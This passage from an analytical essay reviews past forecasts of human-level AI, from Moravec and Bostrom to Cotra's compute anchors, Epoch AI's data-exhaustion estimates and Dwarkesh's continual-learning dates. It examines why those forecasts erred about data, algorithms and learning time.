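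Yudkowsky objected that knowing how much computation a brain uses doesn't show what people could build with the same amount. He thought Cotra's forecast had the same problem, because the first method to work might not need the amounts of compute and data she estimated. He also suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off at around the ability he imagined GPT-4 would have. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, although labs have added a great deal of reinforcement learning to the original training method.

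Karnofsky replied that neither he nor Cotra considered Moravec foolish. He argued that Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would be impressively good if transformative AI arrived by about 2040. That is a reasonable way to score the date, but it gives little support to Moravec's reasoning, since the hardware arrived on time without producing human-level AI. Moravec himself had changed his mind by 1999, when he wrote in *Scientific American* that he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, after an earlier generation that would learn by rehearsing tasks in simulation.

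In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as his lower estimate and 10¹⁷ operations a second as his upper one. He correctly projected that the best supercomputers would reach the lower speed in 2004–2008 and the upper one in 2015–2024. He presented a case for machines much cleverer than people by 2033, but said in 2008 that he put the probability at less than half.

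Bostrom wanted the machine to learn as a child does, which would require learning rules like the brain's, a suitable starting structure, and a rich supply of sensory input. He thought the sensory input was "easily provided even with present technology", with cameras, microphones, touch sensors and robot limbs. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the learning rules and starting structure by about 2012.

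Bostrom's forecast included no time for a machine to grow up. A machine that learned from cameras and conversation in real time would need about 20 years to do so. If it started in 2012, it would finish in 2032 and use up nearly all the time he had allowed. Bostrom did say that later machines could copy what the first had learned, but copying would not shorten the first machine's learning.

Bostrom also doubted backpropagation, the method for calculating gradients in a neural network, because it seemed to work badly in large networks and needed a detailed error signal that the real world rarely provides. It became the standard method anyway, and predicting text supplies the error signal automatically. Cameras are as easy to provide as he thought, but Goldberg's data gap shows that video alone doesn't give a robot the data it needs to move its fingers.

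### Data in the anchors report

Cotra, unlike Moravec and Bostrom, centred her forecast on training. But her dates are for when some project could afford the compute. She acknowledged that, strictly speaking, the probabilities should be lower because datasets and training environments might not be ready by then, but she did not estimate how much lower.

In an online discussion of the report, a researcher who had worked on language benchmarks argued that this assumption deserved much more than a footnote. He attributed GPT-3's success to luck, because next-word prediction happens to have plenty of natural data. He said nobody knew whether the text contained enough information for a model to learn anything harder. A model would predict a physics textbook slightly better if it could do the exercises, because the answers are at the back, but he doubted that models were learning physics this way.

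Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied that money can usually buy data. A company spending $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another $1 billion to hire 2,000 professionals for five years at $100,000 a year each. The critic answered that people think of examples where the data is easy to buy. Karnofsky thought the critic's objection was one of the most compelling to the report, but he expected labs to focus on data once compute was plentiful.

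Cotra's answer, which Karnofsky quotes in his *Reply*, is that her model errs in both directions. She expected it to be too optimistic about dates as early as 2025, because datasets, safety testing or regulation might not be ready even if the compute was affordable, and too pessimistic about dates as late as 2075, because people would probably have found a different route to transformative AI by then. She treated the result as a rough central estimate. This is reasonable up to a point, but she had no evidence that the two errors were of similar size.

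Both sides of the discussion have turned out partly right. Models can now solve hard physics problems, so they learned more from text than the critic expected, though reinforcement learning helped. Labs also spend billions of dollars on experts and practice environments, as Kokotajlo and Karnofsky predicted, which shows that more compute did not automatically provide the data.

### Why Cotra's dates look late

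Cotra's median date was around 2050, and by 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040. In his 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes the late date mainly to underestimated algorithmic progress. He compares forecasts of "effective compute", which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold a year, because training compute alone grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient.

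The number 3.6 appears in the review both for the actual growth in compute and for the whole forecast, which looks like a slip. It is roughly right in both places, however. According to Alexander, the two forecasters were close on spending and chip prices but ignored the lengthening of training runs, and they expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year. If runs lengthened 1.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI found:

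(3.6 ÷ 1.4) × 1.3 ≈ 3.3

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the shortfall therefore came from algorithms, and most of the rest came from longer runs. After five years, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 230.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. By 2019, researchers could match the performance of AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could work directly on the image test but could not yet do the same for transformative AI. Alexander attributes the error to efficiency improving more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research" on this part of her model.

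The effect on the date is large. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, which is 10¹¹ times as much. At constant growth rates:

| Growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year | 20 | 2040 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 11 | 2031 |

Cotra's real median was later than 2040 because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it was high. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn corrected her model with faster algorithmic progress and some other changes, and his version gave a date of about 2036. John Crox made a similar correction to Davidson's model in 2025, using Epoch AI's newer figures, and the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

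Alexander concludes that the choice between Cotra's horizon lengths mattered little, which is true of her average but less so for someone who has to choose one. The short and long anchors differ by a factor of 10⁷. Growth by that factor takes nearly 13 years at the forecast rate and 7 at the actual rate. Faster growth makes a mistake about learning time matter less, but the mistake could still shift a forecast by seven years, which is a long time in AI.

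He also uses METR's results to judge which of Cotra's anchors was right, although METR's time horizon measures something else.

The error was partly about data. Much of the measured gain in efficiency came from better training text, so "algorithmic progress" includes an input that Cotra had assumed would be ready. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody yet knows how late her date is, and the review can compare it only with current expectations.

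### When the text was supposed to run out

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Will we run out of data?*, a well-known forecast of a data shortage. They projected that language models would use up high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, probably before 2026. Lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

"Will we run out of data?" (2022) estimated the stock of high-quality text fairly accurately, at between 4.6 and 17 trillion words, or about 6 to 23 trillion tokens. DeepSeek V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at the end of 2024, and a few months later Qwen 3 exceeded the top of the range with 36 trillion. Progress continued because developers had found other text to use. Qwen 3's data included text that an earlier model had extracted from PDF files, as well as synthetic textbooks, questions and code.

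In 2024 the same group revised the forecast. By then there was good evidence that carefully filtered web pages could work as well as curated collections, and that models could usefully be trained on the same text several times. The group now estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, and that models would use them up between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

The 2024 forecast could easily turn out like the first one, with the count about right but the effect smaller than the word "exhausted" suggests. Labs that get more from each page, or put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, may never need all 300 trillion tokens. The forecast is useful for predicting when labs will have to change their methods, but it is much weaker evidence of when AI progress will slow.

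### Dwarkesh's dates for learning on the job

Dwarkesh's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) treats continual learning as the scarce input. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, and found that he couldn't teach them to improve over time as he could a human employee. He compared this to letting a saxophone student try once, sending them away, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, which wouldn't teach anyone to play well however good the notes were.

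He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager, including chasing up missing receipts. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. He thought the chance of a breakthrough in any one year would fall after about 2030, when training compute could no longer grow so fast.

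Both dates are still in the future, and the evidence so far is mixed. Models still fail most tests of messy tax work, but in 2026 they began to improve with practice at a board game. Dwarkesh's is the only one of these forecasts whose milestone is learning as fast as a person, so it should be easier to tell whether he was right about the obstacle as well as the date.

### Errors that recur

| Forecast | What was scarce | Learning time | Date | Result so far |
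|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Programming labour | Like a child's, but not in the date | About 2000 | Came true around 2025 |
| Good, 1965 | Parallel hardware | No estimate | By 2000 | Too early |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | A general theory | No estimate | About 1995–2023 | Partly true, slightly late |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing speed | Left out | 2010–2020 | Hardware came, AI did not |
| Lenat, 1989 | Hand-entered knowledge | Ten years of typing | End of 1994 | Never happened |
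| Bostrom, 1998 | Hardware and neuroscience | Left out | By 2033 | Open |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training compute | Horizon length | About 2050 | Open, looks late |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | High-quality text | Not relevant | Before 2026 | Count right, little effect |
| Dwarkesh, 2025 | Continual learning | The milestone itself | 2032 | Open |

Good, Moravec and Bostrom all forecast dates for human-level AI without allowing time to teach it. This was a mistake in their reasoning, but Good's and Moravec's dates were wrong because, when they arrived, nobody had a machine that could have made good use of years of teaching. Adding 20 years for teaching would have moved both forecasts in the right direction without correcting that error.

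Forecasters who named a scarce input tended to overlook substitutes for it. Machine learning replaced Turing's programmers, web text replaced Lenat's typists, and filtered pages replaced the curated text that Epoch AI had counted. This is a reason to be cautious about claims, including Reed's, that a particular shortage will stop AI. But it is a poor basis for predicting an early date, because the substitutes for Turing's and Lenat's inputs took decades to arrive.

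The dates also depended heavily on guesses about ideas, for which the forecasters had the least evidence. Solomonoff gave a range of 1 to 50 years for a general theory, Bostrom called his date for neuroscience a wild guess, and Cotra spent the least time on the number that most affected her forecast. Forecasts of when machines will learn as efficiently as people still depend on such guesses.

Nine forecasts are too few to support much more than this. They are not a random sample, since all of them are famous and discuss learning or data. Nor are they independent, because some borrow from others, as Bostrom did from Moravec. They also predict different things, from a five-minute conversation to a transformed economy.

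Yudkowsky cited a rule from the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, which fits Cotra's forecast of 2050 exactly. Karnofsky thought the historical data fitted the rule only loosely. He added that if transformative AI does arrive soon, "a few decades" will have been a good answer for the last few decades.

The record of failed forecasts is also biased towards those that were too early. A forecast that is too early is proven wrong once its date passes, but one that is too late can't be proven wrong until human-level AI arrives. People who expected AI to take centuries also rarely published a year. So even if forecasters had guessed too late as often as too early, nearly all the failures on record by 2026 would be dates that were too early.
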